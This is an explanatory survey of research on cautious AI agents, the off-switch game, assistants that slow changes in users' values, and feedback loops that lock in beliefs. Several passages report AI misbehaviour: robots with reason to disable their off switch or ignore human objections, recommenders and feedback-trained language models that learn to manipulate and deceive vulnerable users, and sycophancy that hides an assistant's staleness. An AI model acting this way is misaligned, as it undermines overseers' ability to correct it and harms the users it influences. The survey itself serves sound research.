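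The strength of the penalty also matters. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent never reached its goal once the penalty's weight, λ, exceeded 1. Reaching the goal ended the trial and left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so the penalty outweighed the reward. The designers had to search for a weight high enough to prevent reckless behaviour but low enough to let the agent finish its task.

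In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) revive attainable utility for language-model agents with a method that adjusts this setting during use. Several weaker overseers score each action a stronger agent proposes, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a safe default. After each step, the weight on the penalty changes by η × (loss − α), where η is a step size and α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will accept. If α is 5 per cent and a bad outcome counts as a loss of 1, one bad outcome raises the weight as much as 19 good steps lower it. The agent therefore becomes bolder when nothing goes wrong, which a fixed penalty does not allow. But the method still compares each action with the safe default, and a missed improvement counts as a loss only if someone defines it as one.

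### An agent that plans for the worst

The penalties above apply to the agent's effects on the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied caution to its beliefs instead. Their agent holds many theories of how its environment works and weighs them by the evidence. It collects the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share of its total belief, say 95 per cent, and then chooses the plan whose worst result under any of those theories is best. The share, β, sets how pessimistic the agent is. (It has nothing to do with the β in the side-effect penalty.)

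Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, possibly a human. When the agent judges that the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, it lets the mentor choose. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it consulting the mentor falls towards zero.

Their main safety result says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, there is a theory that agrees with the true one until the event occurs, after which all reward stops forever. The agent has no evidence against this theory, because the event has never happened. If β is high enough, the theory stays on the agent's list, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or hands the decision to the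 mentor.

The probability that the agent respects precedent in this way is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the weight the agent initially gives that gloomy theory. If w is 0.01, a β of 0.95 makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a probability of 99 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999.

The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, which is a great advantage if the event is a catastrophe. But the proof applies equally to unprecedented improvements. One of Cohen and Hutter's corollaries, "Change is useless", is that with high probability, causing a new event of this kind does not raise the agent's own estimate of its prospects. In the imagined theory, reward stops no matter who causes the event, so an agent that took the theory seriously would have some reason to stop others from causing it, as in the sushi restaurant.

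Even so, the agent can improve on its mentor within the range of what has already happened. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time because heads has a good record. Anything new has to come from the mentor, and the agent turns to the mentor less often over time.

### Avoiding surprise and reducing uncertainty

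A debate in neuroscience raises the same issue about living things. Neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that all organisms act to minimise surprise, meaning how improbable their sensations are under their own model of the world. Critics reply that the least surprising place is a dark, silent room, so the theory seems to imply that animals should find one and stay there, which they don't do.

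Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this "dark-room problem" in a 2012 paper written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston answers that surprise depends on what the organism expects. An animal that evolved in a rich and changing environment expects light, food and company, and would find an empty room very surprising. The theory concerns the average surprise of sensations given a model, H(s | m), while the critics have in mind the variability of the sensations themselves, H(s). For animals that live in caves, the model predicts darkness.

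Thornton, speaking as the theorist, saw a dilemma. If the theory lets an organism have any expectations whatsoever, it fits every possible behaviour and explains none. If the organism has no expectations, the theory predicts the dark room. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone made the same point by comparing the appeal to self-prediction with the behaviourist claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding, which is either false or so broad that it is true of anything anyone does.

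Even if Friston is right, his answer leaves a problem of its own. If surprise depends on a model, and experience shaped the model, then a system that minimises surprise will look for the world it is used to. It will leave the dark room and go back to familiar society. Sun and Firestone also note that a system can remove a mismatch between a prediction and the world by revising the prediction or by changing the world to fit it. Some defenders of the theory suggest that organisms hold some predictions that no evidence can change, such as the prediction that they will drink when thirsty. An AI system with a fixed prediction about how people behave could reduce its errors only by changing their behaviour.

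Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give another reply in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that an agent which minimises its errors over the long run will leave the dark room out of curiosity, because what it learns now by exploring makes later events easier to predict. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* also separates the question of why an agent avoids dull places from the question of why it seeks out new ones.

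"Avoiding uncertainty" can mean avoiding options whose results are uncertain, or it can mean acting to reduce uncertainty. In the two-option example, an agent that avoids uncertain options never tries B, while an agent that wants to reduce its uncertainty tries B first. A's chance of paying out is already known, so the agent learns nothing by trying it. The variance of B's chance, a standard measure of uncertainty, falls from 1/12 to 1/18 after a single try, whether or not B pays out.

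Saying that a system "minimises uncertainty" does not establish whether it will explore. A drive to reduce uncertainty is not always good for openness. The drive fades once the agent has resolved the uncertainty, and an agent that is uncertain about people can reduce that uncertainty either by studying them or by making their lives more uniform.

### The off-switch game

The uncertainty discussed so far is about what will happen. A system can also be uncertain about what people want, which can make it willing to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the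 action or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability c and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 10c − 10(1 − c), or 10(2c − 1). If it waits for a human who always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is 10c. At 80 per cent confidence, acting is worth 6 and waiting is worth 8. At 99 per cent, the figures are 9.8 and 9.9. When the robot is certain the action is good, both are worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting.

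Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that waiting is never worse if the human is rational, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences finds waiting optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

Real people make mistakes, and if the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 10(c − e). That is more than the value of acting at once only when 1 − c is greater than e, so the robot waits only if, by its own estimate, it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. With a human who errs 10 per cent of the time, a robot that is 80 per cent confident waits, and one that is 99 per cent confident goes ahead. Going ahead is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should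 not let the toddler switch it off.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Value of waiting, if the human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

A robot that becomes certain of what people want may go out of date when their values change. In the game the human's preferences are fixed, so a confident robot may well be right. But suppose a robot learned what people wanted ten years ago, and its confidence does not decline with time. When they object to something they used to welcome, the robot's model allows only one explanation, that they are making a mistake. The more its designers have trained it to be sure of its objective, the less weight it gives their objection.

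Keeping the robot uncertain is not a complete answer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the robot and the human each see only part of the situation, the robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

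An agent can also accept correction without being uncertain about human preferences. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent with the stepwise baseline left its off switch alone because disabling it would have greatly changed what the agent could achieve. A penalty on such changes makes the agent cautious in everything else too, whereas a robot that is uncertain about preferences can make large changes as soon as the human agrees to them.

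### From small models to deployed systems

None of these agents is used in a real product. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't be computed for anything much larger than their grids, because it compares every possible state with every other. Cohen and Hutter's agent is an idealisation that a computer could run only with very simple sets of theories. The results show which incentives follow from which rules, but not how often a real system behaves this way.

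The rules describe language models poorly, because developers do not usually give a chatbot a list of options with an uncertainty penalty on each, or a stored picture of the world to preserve. Only experiments on the models themselves can show whether a chatbot leans towards inaction or established views. If it does, the cause is probably its training text and the judgements of its raters.

The payoffs in the models also stay fixed. B pays out 60 per cent of the time whatever the agent has done before, and everyone agrees on what a point is worth. But trying out a new moral outlook can change the standard by which people judge it, and a count of successes and failures can't capture that.

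The risk also depends on how many agents decide independently. If ten agents each make the two-option choice separately and can see one another's results afterwards, the chance that all ten have given up on B is (2/3)^10, or less than 2 per cent. If the ten are copies of one system that share a single record and make a single choice, the chance is still 67 per cent. A society where many people experiment for their own reasons is therefore much better protected than the single agent in the example, but it loses some of that protection if most people take advice from the same few models.

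## Can an assistant that learns a person's values hold that person to them?

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues introduced earlier, AI assistants pull people back towards values they used to hold. Such an assistant can severely slow changes in a person's values, but it holds them back permanently only if it stops learning or follows a standard fixed by someone else.

### Two equations for a person and an assistant

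The model treats a set of values as a point in a space with many dimensions, so a change of values is a movement. V is the user's position and M is the assistant's estimate of it. E, for environment, is the position that would serve the user best under current conditions, which include technology and other people's norms. The strength of the assistant's pull on the user is α, the rate at which the assistant learns about the user is λ, and the rate at which the user learns from the environment is w. (The Greek letters have new meanings in this section.) For one user and one assistant, the equations are:

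dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

At each step, the user moves a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate and a fraction w of the way towards the environment. The assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user.

Suppose the environment moves in one direction at a steady speed v. Eventually all three points move at that speed, with constant distances between them. For the estimate to keep up, λ(V − M) must equal v, so it trails the user by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the user backwards with a force of αv/λ. To move forward at speed v despite this, the user needs w(E − V) to equal v + αv/λ, which gives the user's lag:

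E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw)

With the simulations' default values, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user whose assistant has no pull (α = 0) trails the environment by 20 steps of change. The lag is 40 steps at α = 0.1 and 120 steps at α = 0.5. A step has no fixed length in days, so the ratio between lags is more informative than the number of steps. The assistant multiplies the user's own lag by 1 + α/λ. If people on their own trailed changing conditions by five years, a pull of 0.5 would increase the lag to thirty years.

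The lag also depends on how conditions change. In most of the simulations the environment drifts at random, so its steps partly cancel out. For a pure random walk, the same equations give a typical gap of about 3 steps with no pull and 7 or 8 steps at α = 0.5. The long delays arise only when conditions keep moving in the same direction, as when a population ages or a country industrialises.

### Double stagnation

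In these equations the environment moves at its own pace whatever people do. But laws and institutions also respond to public opinion, so Tomašev and colleagues added a third equation:

dE/dt = v + κ(average V − E)

Here v is the pace set by outside forces such as technology, and κ is the rate at which institutions follow the public. If everything settles to a common speed u, the lag between people and institutions is u(α + λ)/(λw). Substituting this into the third equation gives:

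u = v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ = 0.05, change runs at half its outside pace when the assistants have no pull, at a third when their pull is α = 0.1, and at a seventh when it is α = 0.5. The slowdown to half would happen without assistants, because people and institutions delay each other. The assistants' pull adds to this "double stagnation".

| Assistant's pull (α) | Lag behind steady outside change | Time for the remaining gap to halve after a sudden change | Pace of change if institutions follow users |
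|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 14 steps | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 32 steps | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 89 steps | 1/7 |

Double stagnation is worse than an ordinary lag because the delay keeps growing. If the environment changes independently of the user, the user stays 120 steps behind. When institutions follow users, a society with α = 0.5 covers only about 143 steps' worth of change in 1,000 steps, and it falls further behind the outside pace as long as this lasts. Comparing public opinion with the law would miss most of the slowdown, because the gap between people and their institutions is 10 steps' worth of outside change with no pull and only 17 at α = 0.5.

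### Shocks, trust and flattery

The simulations used 1,000 pairs of users and assistants in a space of 60 dimensions, 40 common to everyone and 20 specific to a local group. Users also drew closer to their neighbours and made small random moves. Each pair's score measured how near the user and the assistant were to the environment's optimum. Final scores fell as the assistants' pull increased.

In one set of trials, they suddenly moved the shared optimum by 0.8, in a space where each dimension runs from −1 to 1, and counted the steps until the average score regained 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with a stronger pull, and much longer when a strong pull (α above 0.25) was combined with an outdated estimate (λ below 0.1).

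In a more extreme trial, the optimum moved by 1.5 at step 30 and the run ended at step 150. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum, and Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped. At the default learning rates, the basic equations imply that the first group would have about 6 per cent of the gap left at the end of the run and the second about 37 per cent. Both gaps would still be shrinking, so the trap in this trial is partly a result of where the run stopped.

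Trust makes the lag harder to detect. In the model, a user relies on the assistant with probability exp(−5d²), where d is the distance between the user and the assistant's estimate. Under steady change this distance is v/λ, which does not depend on α. At the default speed of 0.002 per step, the distance is 0.02, so the user relies on the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time, however far both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

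Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, can hide even a large gap. With λ = 0.01, the gap grows to 0.2 and use falls to about 82 per cent. If sycophancy hides 90 per cent of the penalty for that gap, use rises again to 98 per cent.

However, the basic model leaves out an important way to escape the assistant's pull, which is to use it less. In the model, falling use changes the pair's score but not the strength of the pull, so an assistant that someone has nearly abandoned influences them as much as before. If the pull weakened as use fell, people could free themselves from an obviously outdated assistant, and flattery would do more damage because it would keep them using it.

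A further extension covers people who learn about the world through the assistant. If the assistant's estimate replaces half of what a user would learn from the environment, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 40 steps to 90. The lag grows without limit as that share approaches 100 per cent.

### Groups and a developer's constitution

Tomašev and colleagues also consider two groups whose circumstances call for different values, with optimal positions at +1 and −1 instead of one optimum for everyone. If the groups influence each other with strength s, each settles at w/(w + 2s) of the distance from the midpoint to its own optimum. When w and s are both 0.05, that is a third of the way. As social influence grows, both groups move towards the midpoint, which suits neither.

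The assistant's pull does not appear in that formula. When the environment doesn't change, each assistant's estimate comes to match its user's values and the pull disappears. Social pressure therefore causes the subgroups to collapse to an average, and the same equations would produce this collapse without AI. AI contributes if the assistants also learn from one another's output, because their estimates then converge even when their users have no contact.

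Developers can also pull everyone in the same direction. Some train their models to follow a constitution, a written set of principles for how the model should behave. In the model this is a fixed point C, which attracts each assistant's estimate with strength g while the assistant goes on learning from its user. The effect on the user is a steady pull towards C with strength

p = αg/(λ + g)

Suppose g = 0.1 and the constitution is midway between the two groups. Even with no social influence, each group settles permanently only half of the way to its own optimum when α = 0.1, and a sixth of the way when α = 0.5.

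Under these equations, if the environment moves steadily while the constitution stays fixed, users follow at only w/(w + p) of the environment's speed, again a half or a sixth in the example, so the gap keeps widening. This result assumes that the constitution never changes, but developers do revise these documents. Tomašev and colleagues expect principles that leave room for judgement to cope better with new circumstances than rigid rules, and they suggest constitutions whose principles vary by context.

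### When does delay become permanent?

An assistant that keeps learning and has no constitution causes only delay. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effect of a sudden shock dies away whenever the rates are positive.

If the assistant stops learning (λ = 0), a user whose optimum moves never reaches the new one. The user settles where the two pulls balance, after covering w/(α + w) of the distance. That is a third of the distance at α = 0.1 and 1/11 at α = 0.5.

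If institutions also follow users, frozen assistants eventually stop change completely. With α = 0.5 and κ = 0.05, people stop after moving as far as outside forces would have taken them in 2 steps, and institutions stop after moving as far as those forces would have taken them in 22. The outside pressure continues, but public opinion now cancels it out.

This is the closest the model comes to true lock-in, and it requires everyone to keep the same frozen assistant indefinitely. The simulated population also has no births or deaths, so Tomašev and colleagues limit their conclusions to changes within a generation. A child starts with no stored record for an assistant to preserve. λ may be low, but it stays above zero as long as developers keep replacing models with ones trained on newer judgements.

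Nobody has measured α either. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments showing that language models can change people's opinions. In one, short conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. But those conversations moved people away from their existing beliefs, whereas α describes a pull back towards them. The experiments show that AI can influence people, but provide little evidence of how strong this pull is.

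### Fitting in is not the same as being right

People in the simulations score higher when they match their environment. This is a reasonable measure for norms that mainly help people coordinate, such as how to behave in an online meeting, but a poor measure of moral progress. If a government begins to persecute a minority and most institutions go along with it, the optimum in the model moves towards persecution, because people who accept the new norms get on better. An assistant that kept its user 120 steps behind would lower the user's score while protecting something valuable.

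Reformers have the opposite problem. Someone who opposed slavery in a society organised around it would count as badly adapted, and under the equations that person's values would steadily move back towards the prevailing view. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model "does not distinguish between adaptive and harmful drift", and that attachment to older values could protect human rights. The equations can measure how much an assistant delays a change, but whether the delay does harm depends on the change.

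They also prove that any fixed pull above zero increases the total error. This follows largely from the model's setup. The assistant carries out tasks equally well whatever the value of α, so under steady change the pull adds error and brings no benefit. A fairer test would include some benefit from a stable influence, such as protection against a fad or a manipulative campaign.

### Can the assistant learn faster?

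As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose varying the strength of the pull. It weakens while the user is far from the optimum and returns to its usual strength once the user has caught up. In their simulation, this works well only if the assistant also learns faster during the change. Otherwise its estimate stays near the old position, and the returning pull draws the user back towards it.

To apply this rule, designers would need to know how far a person's values are from the best ones for their circumstances. No one can observe that distance, and the researchers accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals. Whoever chose the signals would decide which changes of mind the assistant should make easier.

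A simpler approach is to keep λ higher all the time. At α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the lag from 120 steps to 30. Recent tests suggest this is hard.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice that a user's preferences have changed. It uses six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a woman who enjoyed philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but never says so. The model is given five possible replies, including one that fits her old preference, and has to choose the one that suits her current preference.

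All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated option more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong options. On average, that option made up 29.2 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with an expected 25 per cent. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on stable ones. These differences are modest, so failing to notice change explains a small part of the errors. The best model answered only 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history.

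In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to each question. The models' accuracy did not improve. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points. An assistant's learning rate is therefore higher for changes that people state than for changes it has to infer, and people may not state a change of values that they have barely noticed themselves.

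In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with facts about a user's life. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and later asks for help with the week's commute. The best model handled such cases correctly 55.2 per cent of the time. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested five memory systems, and none could both keep the facts that stayed true and replace those that had changed. The mechanism that protected stable facts tended to block corrections to outdated ones. These tests cover habits and everyday preferences rather than moral convictions, which may change less often and leave fewer traces in conversation.

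Learning faster also has a drawback, because people sometimes change their answers without changing their minds. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions. People changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved difficult trade-offs. Some appeared to have simplified their way of deciding, while others varied at random, perhaps from tiredness. Their choices alone do not show why they changed. An assistant that follows every change will sometimes act on a lapse of attention, but averaging the answers would make it slow to recognise a real change of mind.

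### Systems that gain from changing people

In the equations above, the assistant gains nothing from holding its user back, but a system trained to score highly may gain from changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its readers more predictable.

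They tested this in a simulated news service, where showing readers a type of article always increased their interest in it, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Some recommenders learned in the ordinary way. For others, the researchers added a second layer of training that ran 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest. This could favour recommenders that had made their readers easier to predict. With this second layer, accuracy rose faster and readers' interests shifted faster and further, although the developers' measure of success was the same. The simulation guaranteed some shift, so the result shows only that the training method can increase it.

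Krueger and colleagues tried to remove recommenders' incentive to change readers' preferences. They rotated the recommenders between groups of readers, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the news service. They also warn against giving a system an incentive to preserve people's preferences, rather than just removing its incentive to change them. Such a system might resist changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

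More direct evidence comes from language models. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

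### Which of a person's preferences should count?

One way to remove a system's incentive to change a person's preferences might be to have it serve the ones they have now and ignore any later ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why this can fail. In their example, Bob at first does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if the system turned him into a believer. A system that serves his original preferences leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it keeps him believing and draws him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will say he wants to stay as he is.

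A system that serves Bob's preferences at each moment has a different fault. Converting him loses 100 points by his original standards, but each later conspiracy story gains 100 points by his new ones. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore converts him. Planning fewer steps ahead removes this incentive but creates others. For example, a recommender that optimises only for the next click will favour clickbait because it ignores the trust it loses later.

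Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and found a flaw in each.

| Preferences the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Rewards this even more, since earlier objections never count |
| Those the person has at the start | Can lock the person in, or leave them unhappy later |
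| Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further |
| Those of each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
| Those of the next moment only | Makes the system less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have, acting only if none would prefer inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

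The last rule, which the researchers propose themselves, allows influence only when the person would be at least as well off by the standards of every self they might become. Bob's original self objects to the conspiracy stories, so the system does nothing. That seems right for Bob, but the system also does nothing for a believer who would be grateful to have been talked out of the theories, because his present self objects. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be so cautious that the system tends to do nothing, or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong.

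Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that influence is unavoidable and try to limit it. One of their five constraints caps how far a person's preferences can differ from those they would develop under a baseline, such as having no system at all. The cap applies both to the difference at any moment and to the total over time. Another constraint requires that people, looking back, do not reject the course their lives have taken. A system could meet this requirement by changing what people approve of, which is one reason to have the cap as well.

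In the DeepMind model at α = 0.5, the assistant leaves the user 100 steps further behind than they would be alone, and the cap counts that difference as influence. A cap of this kind therefore limits holding people back as well as pushing them forward, provided someone can estimate how they would have developed without the assistant.

Kanwal and Tran do not say how large the caps should be, and they have not tested the scheme on people. They also allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for an educational assistant, which would permit much more influence than a comparison with no system. They concede that a no-intervention baseline can protect preferences that already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. In those cases they think preserving people's agency may require intervention, so designers again have to decide which changes count as improvements.

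## Can a model and its users lock each other into false beliefs?

In theory they can, if they trust each other enough and nobody accounts for the users' own influence on the model's answers. Experiments have shown each half of this feedback loop, in which people pass a small bias to a machine and the machine passes a larger one back. Evidence from everyday use is much weaker.

The assistants in the DeepMind model delayed changes in a person's values. An AI that many people share can also make them more confident in what they already believe. Suppose a hundred people each have a weak reason to believe a medicine works. An AI trained on their messages tells them it works. Each person takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although the answer only repeats what they and the others told the AI. The next version learns from these more confident people, and the cycle repeats.

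Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, described this double counting mathematically, simulated it with language models, and looked for signs of it in real conversations. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched in a population, even if no powerful actors or extremely long periods are involved.

### Double counting and the threshold

In their equations, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, such as the true effect of a medicine. At every step, each of them takes a new measurement with some random error. A private estimate is the average of one's own measurements, and an aggregate estimate also includes what one hears from others. The AI hears every user's aggregate estimate, and users hear the AI's but not each other's.

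Each estimate carries a level of confidence, which statisticians call precision. Private confidence, p, rises by the same amount with each measurement. To get the aggregate confidence, q, the AI and each user multiply the confidence they hear from the other by their trust in it, then add the result to their own. The AI's trust in each user is λ1, and each user's trust in the AI is λ2. (These are not the learning rates of the DeepMind model.) Trust of 1 means counting the other's confidence in full, and trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

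user's new q = p + λ2 × (AI's last q)

AI's new q = p + (N − 1)λ1 × (a user's last q)

Adding confidence in this way is correct for independent sources, but here the AI's estimate already contains the user's. Suppose every user's confidence rises by one unit. The AI's confidence then rises by (N − 1)λ1 units at the next step, and each user's rises by another (N − 1)λ1λ2 units one step later, although nobody has measured anything new. These increases shrink over time if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

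With 100 users and trust of 0.1 each way, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly on the threshold, so a slightly different level of trust changes the outcome.

| Trust each way, with 100 users | (N − 1)λ1λ2 | Each echo compared with the last | Where beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 19% weaker | The true value |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Equally strong | The true value, with too much confidence |
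| 0.11 | 1.21 | 21% stronger | A false value |

New measurements eventually outweigh echoes that fade, but if the echoes grow, the earliest measurements gain weight exponentially while new ones add only a steady amount. At trust of 0.11, fifty round trips multiply the weight of early evidence by nearly 14,000. The group then settles on whatever value the early measurements happened to point to, much as the first few draws largely decided the outcome in Pierson's urn. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values of the product. Beliefs approached the truth at 0.9 and 1.0, but settled on a false value in every run at 1.1.

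The preprint also proves a general theorem for any network of people and machines, where the test for lock-in is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of trust levels exceeds 1. It states this theorem for the private estimate, which must be a mistake. A private estimate is an average of independent measurements, so it approaches the truth however much anyone trusts the AI. The proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate estimate, which is the only one for which the claim makes sense.

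### How much the threshold implies

Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a relatively weak condition. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction is enough to meet it. They add that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, so the condition does not automatically hold as the number of users grows.

The result also depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence as if they were independent witnesses. An AI that averaged its users would in effect set λ1 to 1/(N − 1), which reduces the product to λ2. Beliefs would then lock in only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. For one person with a personal assistant, lock-in requires λ1λ2 to exceed 1, so at least one of them has to rate the other's evidence above its own. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate either level of trust for a real chatbot.

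The false value can be close to the truth. With 100 users and trust of 0.11, the equations imply that the group's error is typically only about 3 per cent of the usual error in a single measurement, because many people's early errors largely cancel out. The greater harm is that the group stops learning. If the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, as first reports about a new disease might, better evidence would arrive too late to correct the group's belief.

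The lock-in lasts only while trust stays high. The aggregate estimates in the equations depend at every step on private measurements and what others currently report. If trust fell from 0.11 to 0.09, the inflated confidence from fifty round trips would fade within about 45 more round trips, and beliefs would move back towards the truth. Real people might recover more slowly, since few keep a private record of evidence separate from what they have heard.

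Another model, from Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), bears on how often an AI should learn from its users. In the model, each person receives one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI also averages the population's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Everyone eventually agrees, but the consensus can differ from a simple average of the original evidence because some groups have more influence than others.

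Designers can correct for this by giving some groups more weight in the training data, but they don't know exactly who listens to whom. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates slowly enough, some sets of weights improve the consensus across a broad range of possible societies. If it updates too quickly, no appreciable range of weights does, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just shaped. They also find that separate AIs trained on local or specialised data improve learning in every case they consider, and that replacing these with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one topic.

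In the DeepMind model, by contrast, faster learning was the remedy. An assistant that serves one person's changing values needs recent information about that person, whereas an AI that pools evidence about a fixed fact needs information it has not already influenced. A chatbot that does both jobs will do at least one of them worse if it learns at the same speed for each.

### Language models as simulated users

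To test the idea in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and included whether population decline is good for young people and whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and offered a view, and the simulated people revised their beliefs according to an assigned level of trust. A larger model then placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

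Variety fell on all four topics, and beliefs gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, the agents started in two camps with an average belief near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They directed agents to take an "unambiguous stance" and not to call the issue complex, which discourages moderate answers. They also had the authority choose one of the beliefs it was shown, and the published transcripts list only five beliefs per consultation. Repeated copying from small samples reduces variety by chance, even without bias or overconfidence.

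There was also no comparison with agents left alone. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 25 agents who discussed four contested topics for ten rounds. Agents who saw only their own earlier replies still lost 44 per cent of the variance in their opinions on average. Groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs, and in 53 runs every agent with an opinion was on the same side. Interaction therefore increases convergence, but much of the convergence in such simulations can come from the language model itself. These agents read one another's messages instead of consulting a shared authority, and Fadel and colleagues limit their conclusions to language models.

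### What happened on WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT on a public website over about a year. They reasoned that if each new version of a model learns from people and then influences them, the ideas in people's messages should become less varied, especially after a new version arrives.

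They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the bottom and broad groups above. Their main analysis used the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they considered random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the size of the whole tree and B the size of that branch, diversity is

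1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a branch of a thousand concepts, T/B would be 1,000 and the score would be 0.5.

Over time, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both changes were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell with both models. They suggest that people may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but say this would not explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

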